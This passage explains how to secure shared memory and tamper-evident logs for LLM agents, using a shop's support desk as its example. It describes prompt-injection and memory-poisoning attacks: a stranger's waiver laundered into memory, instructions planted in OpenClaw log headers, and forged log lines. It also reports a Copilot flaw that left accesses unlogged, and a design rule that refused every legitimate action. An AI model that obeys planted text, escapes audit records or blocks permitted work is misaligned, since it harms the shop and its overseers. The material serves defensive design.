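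Short retention limits how much a single break-in can expose. If the shop keeps traces for 30 days instead of two years, and its agents produce them at a steady rate, an intruder will find about 4% as many. But short retention can also delete evidence that an investigator needs. In Schneider's example, an injection in February caused damage in April. By then the shop would have deleted the February trace, and the investigator could not read the original mail.

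The shop can keep provenance records longer than the text they describe. Lin and colleagues note that a record of which memories came from which sources does not need to include the deleted source itself. In April, the investigator could still see that the waiver came from an email received on a particular day in February, and could find other notes derived from that email.

*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* points out that deletion also has to cover those derived notes and any summaries, embeddings and caches that hold the same information. In one of GateMem's examples, an agent used older evidence to reconstruct or confirm information it should have forgotten.

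Separate encryption keys can make deletion more thorough. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which records every source that the model could see when it wrote a derived memory. Deleting a source makes the protected contents of all memories linked to it unreadable, even to an attacker who later obtains the store and the current keys. How much other information is lost depends on how much text each summary covers. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when it covered four turns. The accuracy of later answers, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries.

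The shop could also encrypt each customer's logs with a different key. Someone who copied the disk would then need many keys to read everything, although an intruder who controlled the running gateway could use any keys it held. An investigator searching every customer's logs for the wording of the waiver would also need permission to use all the keys, and she could not recover records whose keys the shop had destroyed. The stranger might ask the shop to erase his data, which would destroy the evidence against him unless the shop had already set those records aside for the investigation.

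## Who should be allowed to read and write shared memory?

Encrypting each customer's records limits what a thief can open, but the shop must still decide who gets the keys. It must also decide who may read and who may write every other kind of record in its shared memory. An access matrix lists these decisions, with a row for each principal and a column for each kind of record.

| Principal | Customer facts | Staff notes | Refund procedures | Settings |
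|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Add, marked as unconfirmed | No access | No access | No access |
| Assistant agent | Read what the employee asking may read | Read and add on that employee's behalf | Read | No access |
| Refund agent | Read for the customer it is paying | No access | Read | No access |
| Trainee | Read for her own customers | Read and add | Read | No access |
| Manager | Read and correct | Read, add and delete | Propose or approve a change | Read and change |

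The intake agent has no access to refund procedures, so a stranger's mail should not be able to change them. But the agent could still save "This customer does not need a receipt" as a customer fact, and a refund agent that reads everything as free text might obey it. The matrix limits where a principal can write but not how a model later interprets the text. The shop can prevent this by making the waiver a separate field that only a manager can fill in, and by having the payment software check that field without relying on the model.

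### Roles, rows and the person asking

Administrators usually define roles, such as trainee or manager, and give each role the permissions in its row of the matrix, rather than setting permissions for each person. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace with three roles. Owners control the workspace and its memory, stewards edit its contents and task specifications, and viewers can load it and ask questions but cannot change the original. An agent answers viewers' questions using the workspace's memory, so even viewers can learn whatever the agent reveals in its answers. The workspace keeps no conversation transcripts or tool logs, which limits what the agent can reveal.

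If access depended only on role, every trainee could read the facts about every customer. Row-level rules, which Moltbook's database lacked, can limit each trainee to facts about the customers on her own list.

These rules fail if the database can identify only the agent making a request. The assistant agent serves both trainees and managers, so its account needs access to everything any of them may read. When a trainee asks about a customer who isn't hers, the request comes from an authorized agent, so the database returns the record.

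Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user without access to that directory named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission to write there when it should have checked the user's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

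The shop can get much of the same protection by checking two principals on every request:

allowed = permissions of the agent ∩ permissions of the employee

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in both sets count. A trainee cannot use the assistant to read anything she couldn't read herself, and a manager cannot change settings through it because it lacks that permission. The software must take the employee's identity from her sign-in. If it relied on a name in the model's output, a trainee could get the manager's permissions by claiming in her question to be the manager. Scheduled jobs have no employee behind them, so each one needs its own narrow permissions.

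Checking permission to read a record does not control what happens to the information afterward. Suppose a manager asks the assistant about a suspected fraud, and the assistant saves a summary in the staff notes. A trainee who can read the staff notes can then read the summary without opening the original record.

### Where secrecy and integrity rules conflict

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for the US Air Force that dealt with leaks of this sort. It gives every record and every principal a secrecy level. A principal may read only records at or below its own level and write only to records at or above it.

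Suppose one of the shop's refund procedures is to pay claims under $30 without a receipt. Customers must not learn the limit, or some would repeatedly claim $29, so the procedure belongs at the staff level. The intake agent, which handles mail from the public, stays at the public level and cannot read the procedure. The refund agent can read it, but may then write nothing public, not even a message telling a customer that her refund is on its way. The write rule is there because any program that has read a secret might pass it on, which is a sensible concern with a model that strangers can deceive. To send refund messages, the shop would need an exception, such as a fixed message in which the agent fills in only the amount.

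The Bell–LaPadula rules do not keep the refund procedure accurate. They let a public-level program add text to a staff-level record, because doing so reveals nothing to the public. The stranger's waiver could enter the procedure this way without breaking any of the rules.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed both rules to protect accuracy. Under its strict policy, a principal may write only at or below its own integrity level and read only at or above it. The intake agent works with strangers' text, so it has low integrity and cannot alter the procedure. The refund agent has high integrity, so it cannot read the strangers' text.

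| Flow of information | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent adds text to the refund procedure | Allows | Forbids |
| Refund agent reads a customer's mail | Allows | Forbids |
| Intake agent reads the refund procedure | Forbids | Allows |
| Refund agent writes to a customer | Forbids | Allows |

If the shop used a single scale for secrecy and integrity and enforced both models, no information could move between levels. Each record therefore needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity. For example, the shop's returns policy is public but reliable, while a customer's complaint is private and unconfirmed.

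Even with two labels, the strict policy is impractical, because the refund agent has to read a customer's request to process it. Biba also described a less strict policy, in which a principal may read less reliable material but its own integrity then drops to the level of that material. The refund agent could read the request but would then lose the right to pay without approval, much as David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges would require. Zha and Wang argue that agents invert the traditional view of access control, because reading hostile text corrupts the program that decides what to do next. Biba restricted reading for the same reason, so the idea is older than they suggest.

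David Clark and David Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, proposed a model closer to bookkeeping, in which users can change important data only by running certified procedures. Certification means that someone has checked that the procedure leaves the data in a valid state. Administrators specify which user may run which procedure on which data. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, which prevents one person from both creating a loophole and using it.

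A manager would change the $30 limit by running a small program that accepts a number within a set range, records the reason and waits for a second manager to approve. A customer's mail is unchecked input, which a certified procedure must either validate or reject. A language model cannot be a certified procedure, because nobody can show that it always leaves the records valid. The model can suggest a new limit and leave the rest to ordinary code and the two managers. But in a shop with only two administrators, no change can take effect while one is away.

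### Labels that follow the text

The saved summary of the fraud investigation leaked because it did not keep the restrictions on its source. Dorothy Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how labels should combine when a program combines data. Some recent agents use the same method. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), they commonly mark data as trusted or untrusted, and either mark it as public or secret or list who may read it. When software merges several sources into a summary, the summary's labels are

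integrity = the lowest integrity of any source

readers = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ …

Suppose the assistant agent merges three records about one customer, whose mail complains about the returns clerk.

| Record | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Refund procedure | Trusted | Manager, returns clerk, trainee |
| Manager's note on suspected fraud | Trusted | Manager, returns clerk |
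| Customer's mail | Untrusted | Manager, trainee |
| Summary of all three | Untrusted | Manager |

Only the manager may read the summary, although the clerk and the trainee can each read two of its three sources. The refund agent may not base a payment on it, even if the sentence it needs came from the procedure. Models do not reliably separate sources that share a context, so the software has to treat every sentence in the summary as if it could have come from the most confidential or least trusted source.

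Repeated merging causes label creep, in which nearly everything ends up labelled untrusted. Suppose 5% of the shop's notes are untrusted and each summary draws on ten notes picked at random. About 40% of the summaries will include at least one untrusted note (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the agent then summarises those summaries ten at a time, 99.4% of the results will be untrusted (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way. Employees who had to approve every action based on an untrusted summary would probably stop reading what they approved.

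*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) compared two rules on 13 scripted tasks, such as bank transfers, that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The first rule treated the whole context as untrusted and refused all 13 legitimate actions. The second checked each value separately, which allowed nine of those actions and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied. For example, it could allow a transfer if the recipient came from a trusted bill, even with an untrusted note in the same context. The tasks were too few and too artificial to predict results in an office, but checking values separately clearly reduces wrongful refusals.

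### When permissions change

A list of readers also goes out of date as staff join, change jobs and leave. Collaborative Memory, a system that Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps private and shared stores and represents permissions as a graph. According to *AIM* (2026), the graph links users to the agents they may use, and Lin and colleagues describe it as changing over time. The shop could add links for a temporary worker who handles refunds in December and remove them in January, and later searches would follow the new graph.

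*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls access lists for agent memory "natural but unexplored" and says that current frameworks either share everything or keep each agent's memory separate. "Unexplored" is an overstatement, because Collaborative Memory had already explored options between those two, but the description of current frameworks may still fit the ones most developers use.

An agent keeps what it learned under a permission after that permission is removed. Lin and colleagues propose testing this with a project assistant that stores a restricted setting for a coworker and uses it in handover notes. Testers would run the same history three times, with the coworker keeping access in one run, losing it in another, and losing and regaining it in the third. After she loses access, the next handover note should leave out the setting, but the assistant may still include it under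 the old policy. After she regains access, the assistant may keep refusing because it remembers an earlier refusal. A test that checked only the database's permissions would miss both errors.

Moving an entry from a private store to a shared one needs a separate check. Lin and colleagues point out that a second agent may then get evidence collected for a different task. For instance, an employee might let the assistant remember a customer's illness so it can arrange a delivery, without expecting the refund agent to see it.

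*GateMem* tests shared-memory agents with 2,218 hidden checks and 91 long scenarios involving several people. Across the systems and models tested, usefulness, access control and forgetting consistently traded off against one another.

### Stopping summaries from gaining authority

Inherited labels work only if they stay attached when an agent writes to memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that summarising tends to detach them. Models rewrote outside text as if it were part of the user's history in 95.8% to 100% of cases on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, even where few of the attacks succeeded. In another set of tests, the rewritten memories led the worst-affected model to take the attacker's chosen action in 93.3% of cases. Filters based on wording either missed the attacks or blocked legitimate actions too. A defence that instead used the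 platform's own record of each entry's origin allowed no unauthorised actions.

MemLineage protects that record with digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a private key can produce and that others can check. Like the codes in SMSR, they do not stop a false note that the intake agent itself saves. MemLineage therefore also records each entry's parents, the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Every parent has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much it influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material, and a new entry *c* takes the worst level among its parents *p* whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

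trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The stranger's mail has level 3. If its weight is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, the intake agent's note also gets level 3. The refund agent can still recall the note, but a check before payment blocks any transfer that relies on it.

Ouyang and Hou prove that the label survives any chain of summaries in which every link's weight is above the threshold. This guarantee depends on how good the weights are. In one of their examples, a judging model becomes less confident at each step, and the weights fall from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou first call this default conservative but later admit that it is the most permissive choice for the check before an action.

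An attacker could exploit the default by getting the agent to save a note without recording its source. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on any memory without a recorded parent, including a reminder the user wrote herself, unless she confirms it again. The developers could instead give every item in the context a weight of 1, which stops labels from fading but brings back label creep.

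In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. In tests with live models, an undefended agent running gpt-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and with MemLineage it never did. On gpt-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 2 of 10 trials to 0 of 10, but with so few trials, the true rate with the defence could be as high as 28%. A third model, gpt-5.2, never carried out the action, even without a defence.

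MemLineage can also repair a payment by replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. In six banking tests, it blocked every attack this way and completed five of the legitimate tasks. The benchmark supplied the correct bill details, but the shop would have to get them from a source it trusts, such as its own order system.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, presents TMA-NM, which does not estimate influence at all. When software writes an entry, it fixes the entry's authority according to the channel the content came through:

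| Origin | Authority |
|---|---|
| User or trusted tool | May support an action |
| Agent's own note | May inform an answer |
| Outside material | May not support an action |

A note that an agent derives from outside material keeps the lowest authority, however the agent words it. The same applies when a trusted tool repeats untrusted input. If the refund agent passes an account number from the stranger's mail through a trusted formatting tool, the number is still untrusted.

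A value can gain authority only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the specific action. An approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment. Ten emails repeating the same waiver do not raise its authority. But a genuine change of address also arrives by email, so the shop could not ship to the new address until two trusted systems held it or an employee approved it.

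Louck tested the TMA-NM defence on eight models. Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and laundered ones 68%. With TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts at each of the four types of attack succeeded, which puts the likely upper limit for each type at about 2%. Every legitimate action with two confirmations went ahead, and every legitimate action without them waited for the user's approval. When Louck removed the confirmation route in a related test, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

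Louck also checked by computer all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the design, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no way for outside material to cause an unauthorized action. A further argument, checked partly by machine and partly by hand, extends the result to larger systems. The result assumes that the software identifies every channel correctly and that the confirming sources are independent. In tests where the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

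The support desk would need more than TMA-NM provides. Louck excludes memory shared between agents from the study. The design gives material from "the user" full authority, which is reasonable for a personal assistant with one owner. In a shared store, the software must also record which user wrote each entry, or a trainee's note will have as much authority as a manager's. Because TMA-NM controls only actions, the assistant agent could still repeat a false return period to staff.

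### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

CaMeL and FIDES apply labels while an agent carries out a task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose an employee asks the assistant agent to send a replacement to the address in a customer's latest email. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and orders the shipment. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but it cannot call tools or give the planning model instructions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the address with labels that record its source and who may read it.

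If the email also contains a demand for a $500 refund, nothing happens, because the program has no refund step. The email can still supply a false address, because the program takes the address from it. Before the shipment goes out, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the order. The shop could set the policy to refuse any address that came only from an email.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that limits which services an agent can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse to send the message because of where the data came from. One weakness the paper identifies is that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, in which features such as error handling make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

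*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which tracks labels through a task and hides selected information from the planning model. Reading one untrusted email therefore need not make the rest of the task untrusted. On AgentDojo, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely but was modestly less useful than unprotected agents.

Both systems are weaker when a task depends on memory. If the employee asks the agent to "follow the usual refund procedure", the planning model has to read the procedure, and a hostile change to it could alter the plan, so the shop still needs strict rules about who can edit it. Labels can also get lost between tasks. Ouyang and Hou say that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, so an address that the intake agent saves today could look trustworthy to the refund agent next week. They suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage,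 which would keep the labels in memory, but they do not test the combination.

Louck's benchmark tested a stand-in for systems like CaMeL and FIDES. Louck programmed it to treat everything in memory as clean, and poisoned-memory attacks succeeded against it at the same rates as against an undefended agent, 84% and 68%. Louck called this setup the best case for such systems, but it is the worst case when the store is poisoned. The results show what happens when labels are missing from memory, and are little evidence of how CaMeL would perform if they were there.

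### Authorized entries can still be false

Lin and colleagues include access rules in Verifiable Memory Governance, a set of five requirements for memory systems. Write authorization requires every entry to have a known, authenticated source that had permission to write it at the time. In symbols, for every entry *m* in the memory M_t at time *t*,

src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Here src(m) is the source, ⊥ means the source is missing, and t_w(m) is the time of writing. The function auth_W equals 1 if the source is authenticated, the software has tied the source to this particular write, and the policy allowed the write.

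Principal-scoped retrieval requires a search to return only entries that the person or agent asking may currently read. For every query *q* and principal *π*,

R(q, π, M_t) ⊆ { m ∈ M_t : π ∈ scope(m) }

R is the set of entries the search returns, and scope(m) is the set of principals currently allowed to read *m*. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left must also be in the set on the right. The rule covers individual entries, so a summary needs a separate check before anyone sees it. MemLeak's ownership checks are one way to meet the requirement.

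An empty memory satisfies both formulas, so Lin and colleagues also require a system to do better on authorized tasks with memory on than with it off, and to reach a minimum score that the testers set in advance.

Whether the stranger's waiver gets through depends largely on which source the software records. If it records the intake agent, and the policy lets that agent add customer facts, the waiver gets through. If it records an unknown sender, the policy can reject the waiver or hold it for approval.

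An entry can be false even when its source is recorded correctly. Suppose the returns clerk misreads a memo and records a return period of 60 days instead of 30. She has signed in and has permission to write the note, and the software signs it and records her as its origin. MemLineage and TMA-NM would treat the note as trusted. They would also trust a note that a dishonest colleague wrote from his own account, as the attacker does in MINJA. Provenance would help the manager find the author and every summary based on the note, but only after somebody noticed the mistake. Lin and colleagues say that acting on a stored value also requires checking its factual basis and whether the action is permitted.

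How to check an entry depends on what it claims. Software can compare a return period with the published policy before the assistant agent repeats it. Entries can also go out of date. Lin and colleagues note that an old policy can be relevant to an audit of past decisions but unsuitable for guiding a task today, so procedures need start and end dates. For claims about past events, they describe Proof-of-Execution Memory, in which an agent can't skip a check that a note lists as done until it finds a receipt from the software that performed the check. Similarly, if a note lists a refund as approved by a manager, the refund agent would look for the record of that approval. No such record exists for a customer's claim that a kettle arrived broken, so an employee has to decide whether to believe it.

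## How can logs be falsified, and how can tampering be made visible?

When the refund agent checks the log for a manager's approval, it relies on the log being accurate. A log can fail in four ways, and each needs a different defence.

| Failure | Support-desk example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The log contains a manager's approval that she never gave. | Encode outside text before logging it, and compare the log with a record kept elsewhere. |
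| Missing entry | The refund agent pays a customer and the log has no entry for it. | Have the payment system record every payment. |
| Altered or deleted entry | An employee removes the entries for refunds to a friend. | Link the entries with hashes and keep the latest hash elsewhere. |
| Hostile text | A stranger leaves a sentence in the log that an agent later follows as an instruction. | Treat the log as untrusted whenever an agent reads it. |

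### Forging an entry through ordinary input

Someone who cannot open a log may still be able to add entries to it, because software often logs what outside users type. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how this works.

Suppose the support desk has a web form that expects an order number. If a customer types letters instead, the software logs an error along with the text it rejected. A dishonest customer types a few letters, a line break, and then a line in the log's own format stating that a manager approved his refund. That second line now looks like a genuine log entry. In MITRE's example, the forged line makes another user appear to have logged out. An attacker can use forged entries to hide what he did or incriminate someone else. Unexpected characters can also make the log file useless to programs that process it.

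The software should write any line break in an order number as visible characters, so that everything the customer typed stays inside one field of one log entry. This is necessary even if the software rejects bad order numbers, because it still has to log the failure. MITRE warns against relying only on a list of forbidden characters, which will probably miss something. It also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can restore a dangerous character after the check.

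Encoding protects people and programs that rely on the log's layout, but it leaves the words inside the field unchanged, so those words can still influence a language model.

### Hostile text in OpenClaw's logs

Staff at Eye Security, a European security company, installed OpenClaw on a spare computer and asked the agent to help them fix their configuration. The agent did so by reading its own logs. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the staff found thousands of warnings in the same logs, some containing text that outside programs had supplied.

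A program that connects to the gateway sends headers, which contain information such as the program's name and the website the request came from. If the connection closed before it was fully established, the gateway copied two of these headers into the log unchanged. The sender did not have to log in and could include almost 14,800 characters. An attacker could leave instructions in the log for the agent to read when someone asked it to investigate a problem. A stronger login would not have prevented this, because a log needs to record failed connections.

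Eye Security's researchers showed that an outsider could put text in the log and that the agent would read it. In their test, the agent recognised the injected text, warned the user and took no harmful action. Eye Security says it could not reliably make the model follow the instructions, but does not say how many times it tried. Another model or better-written text might give a different result. Eye Security estimated that more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet, but did not establish how many had the flaw or let the agent read its logs.

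OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, before Eye Security published its report. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), the gateway now removes control characters from the headers and limits their length. The advisory rates the severity as low, which is fair for what the researchers demonstrated, and considers the impact limited if nobody feeds the logs to a language model or other automation.

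GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-117, but the usual remedy for that weakness is only partial here because a short instruction in plain English contains no control characters and could pass the new check. GitHub therefore also advises users to treat logs as untrusted and never to carry out instructions from them automatically. Eye Security goes further and recommends designing agents not to read raw logs containing outside text.

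The shop could follow this advice by giving the assistant agent only the time, connection number and error code of each failure, which are often enough to find a configuration mistake. If an agent needs the full text, it should have no payment tool and no permission to write to shared memory. With that permission, it might save the hostile sentence as a note, which would remain after the shop deleted the log.

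### Actions that leave no entry

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users access and summarise files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 without notifying customers.

The resource an agent accesses should write the log, so that the record does not depend on the agent. A file server, for example, handles every request to open a file. If the server logs each one, an agent cannot open a file without leaving an entry. The entry should name both the agent and the employee it was serving, or an investigator will learn only that the agent opened the file. Investigators still need the agent's own trace, because the server does not receive the prompt or the memories behind the request.

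Ordinary design mistakes can also leave gaps in logs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of several coding agents. One agent, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When its model sent several at once, or one with an invalid input, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The software did not carry out the rejected requests, so the records omitted no completed action, but an investigator could not use them to see everything the model had tried to do.

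A crash can leave a gap in the log if the software acts first and writes the entry afterward. *Janus* (2026) saves the entry before the action takes effect. A crash may then leave an entry for an action that never happened. If the action was a payment by a shop, for example, the shop can resolve the entry by checking with its bank.

Companies also use services that other organisations run. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. An intruder who controls the shop's agent and gateway can't forge or erase the receipt. He also can't make the service encrypt it with his key, because the agent's access token contains the owner's encryption key, and changing it would invalidate the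 token's signature.

Figuera acknowledges that Sello produces no receipt if an agent avoids the participating services, and that a dishonest service could work with the agent's operator to produce false receipts. Services also currently have little reason to adopt Sello. For payments, the shop can already get much of the benefit by comparing its log with its bank statement each day.

### Linking entries with hashes

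A log that was accurate when the software wrote it can still change later. The usual way to reveal changes is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash chain combines each entry with the hash before it:

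h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry number *i*, and the chain starts from a fixed value.

Suppose entry 400 of 1,000 records a $900 refund to an employee's friend. If the employee changes the amount to $90, the entry no longer matches its hash, h(400). If he corrects h(400), h(401) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But an employee who controls the whole store can recompute all 601 hashes almost instantly, because the hash function is public. He could also delete the last 50 entries, which would leave a valid chain of 950.

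Someone must therefore keep the latest hash where the employee cannot change it. If the gateway sends h(1000) to the shop's accountant, a recomputed chain will end in a different value, and a shortened one will not reach entry 1,000. Signing the latest hash also helps if the employee cannot use the signing key. He could still cut the log back to an older signed hash and claim it is the latest, so whoever checks the log needs to know how long it should be.

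*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps an agent's permissions and log on a separate machine, lets operators retrieve the log's latest hash and store it elsewhere. According to the paper, only a hash stored outside the system can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the whole log.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this kind of protection on a log of 10,000 agent actions. They made each type of change at ten positions, including the last two entries. The figures show how many changes their software detected.

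| Change | Hash chain alone | Also sealing entries in batches of 100 | Also publishing a hash of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. It also never detected a second version of the log. A company could keep two valid logs and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator, and each would pass a check on its own. The customer and the regulator could discover the difference only by checking their logs against a hash that both can see.

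These results follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the code works. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar success with a chain that mixes a secret key into every hash. The chain detected all 500 attempts at tampering, but each log had only ten entries. The tests used five methods of tampering, and none of them removed the end of the log or assumed that the attacker had the key. Those are the hardest cases for such a chain.

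### Keys that protect earlier entries

A secret key prevents an intruder from recomputing the chain only until he finds the key, which is often on the same machine. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a paper from 1998, solved this by replacing the key after every entry:

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

The software uses the current key K(i) and the chain's latest hash to compute a code for entry *i*. It then hashes K(i) to get the next key and destroys K(i). If an intruder takes over the gateway after entry 5,000 and finds K(5001), he can forge entries from then on. He cannot forge codes for earlier entries, a property called forward security, because he cannot run the hash function backward to get K(5000). A trusted machine that holds the first key can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

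The same keys also produce the encryption key for each entry, so the intruder cannot read earlier entries. This would protect old traces from theft, but it would also prevent the gateway from reading them. An agent that debugs problems by reading its own logs, as OpenClaw does, would have to request access from the trusted machine.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder decides what they contain. Cryptography also can't prevent the intruder from deleting earlier entries, but it ensures that the trusted machine will notice when it next receives the log. They also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one should simply send each entry there immediately. Most companies can do that, since their agents need a connection to work. Keys that change over time are more useful for a device that is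 often offline, or for entries still waiting to be sent.

The method also depends on destroying every copy of the old keys. If a backup of the gateway contains K(3000), an intruder who finds it can calculate every later key and forge entries from 3,000 onward.

### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose a customer disputes a refund, and an outside auditor wants to check that the refund is in the shop's log of a million entries. She should not have to read everyone else's entries. A hash chain can use a hash of each entry in place of its text, but she would still need a hash for every later entry. For an entry chosen at random, that averages about half a million hashes, or 16 MB.

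A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 has three hashes:

1. The hash of entry 4, which the auditor combines with the hash of entry 3.
2. The hash covering entries 1 and 2, which she combines with the result.
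3. The hash covering entries 5 to 8, which gives her the root.

If her result matches the root that the shop published earlier, entry 3 was in the log and has not changed. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so for *n* entries

proof size = log₂(n), rounded up, × 32 bytes

For a million entries, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so the auditor needs 20 hashes (640 bytes), the entry itself and a root she trusts.

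*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapts Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, the paper estimates that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that the log contains a randomly chosen event, while the prototype's proof took 3 KB. The design also lets an auditor who kept yesterday's root hash verify that today's root hash covers everything yesterday's did, without downloading the log.

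Crosby and Wallach emphasise that somebody has to make these checks, because nobody will discover tampering in a log that is never examined. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive, or the log's operator could show each of them a different version.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees in public logs of website certificates, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits it with bringing the method to internet scale. Website owners have a reason to watch these logs, since a false certificate could let someone impersonate their sites. Nobody outside the shop has a similar reason to watch its refund log, so the shop would have to appoint an auditor. NovaFabric applies the method to agents. It signs the complete record of each session, adds a trusted timestamp and keeps a separate Merkle log for each tenant.

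### What the protection costs

Hashing adds little delay to an agent that already waits seconds for its model to answer. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and their full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes that they describe as added are the totals for recording an event. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to seal a batch and sign the message that would publish its hash. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, but the pattern was similar in five real runs of SWE-agent with 38 events in total.

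*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which records agents' actions on a personal computer and checks them against the agents' permissions. It handled about 400 actions per second, and a typical action took under 1.3 milliseconds. Its proof for a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes, the 14 hashes expected for a log of that size. PunkGo does not protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the whole hash tree.

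Agent Flight Recorder publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave more of the latest events unprotected. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of the log if each batch holds 100 events, or about 17 minutes if each holds 1,000.

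Few companies need a blockchain to make log tampering visible. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. For checks within a company, they say a hash chain and write-once storage are enough.

### A protected log can still be false or incomplete

Hashes and signatures show whether a record has changed since the software wrote it, but not whether it was true to begin with. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent Aider, then made the software keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

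They also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and one of these also had a checksum, but in each case the framework's own software wrote the log. This audit relied on one language model's reading of the code, though a second model also found no framework that met the standard.

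Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent record when trying to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records had been tampered with.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Original records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
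| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but only by also wrongly flagging two in five originals. The researchers chose changes that were hard to notice, so readers might do better against a careless forger.

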